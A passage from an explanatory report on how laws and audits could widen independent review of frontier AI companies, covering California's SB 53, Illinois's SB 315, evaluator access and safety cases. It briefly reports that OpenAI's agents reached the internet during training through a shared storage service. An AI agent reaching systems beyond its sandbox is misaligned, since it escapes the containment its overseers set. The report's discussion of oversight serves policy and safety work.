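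After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including any chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had weaker protection at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from their report. But an evaluator who receives only the model can't find problems in the rest of the company's systems. For example, access to GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents shared a storage service connected to the internet.

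SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved, but it doesn't require any outside review. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for independent audits. However, an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will miss any combination that the plan leaves out.

Audits also need to be independent in practice. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. They list proposed remedies, including shared funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and a list of approved auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation. Rotation makes combinations harder to review, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems fit together.

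Audits of whole systems or organisations are still uncommon in AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows that companies can enable them, but the four companies in it volunteered, and a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals and promises from 2026 would widen these reviews. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would fill a gap in the Code, which requires developers to complete a full assessment only before release. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet during training. A safety case at that stage would have given reviewers a chance to ask what the training environment shared with other systems.

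Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators review how it develops its models could also help. People working inside a company, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, can examine its passwords, networks and staff decisions as well as its models. To find dangerous combinations, the evaluators would need permission to follow a problem from one team to another. They would also need the right to publish without the company's approval.

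AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. In California, however, they would have to comply with any of its commitments that they copied into their published safety plans.

### What could a law require now?

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by the obstacle to solving them. Sometimes people broadly agree on what to do but companies aren't doing it. Sometimes established risk management methods don't suit AI, and sometimes experts don't agree on an answer.

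| Problem | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Considering a model's access, its settings and how people work with it | Companies aren't putting accepted ideas into practice |
| Identifying risks that come from complex interactions | Established methods don't work well enough for AI |
| Building risk models that capture how risks depend on each other | Experts don't agree on a method |

Lawmakers could now require a company to list the tools, passwords, time limits and shared services an agent will have, and to test the agent at least once with all of them in place. The company could also have to name anything that could disable several safeguards at once. An inspector could check all of this without settling any scientific dispute.

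A law that required a numerical score for every interaction would be premature, because companies would have to make up many of the numbers without data. A made-up score might be worse than none if it persuaded a regulator that somebody had measured the risk.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. The department does not have to review the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is limited to a single incident.
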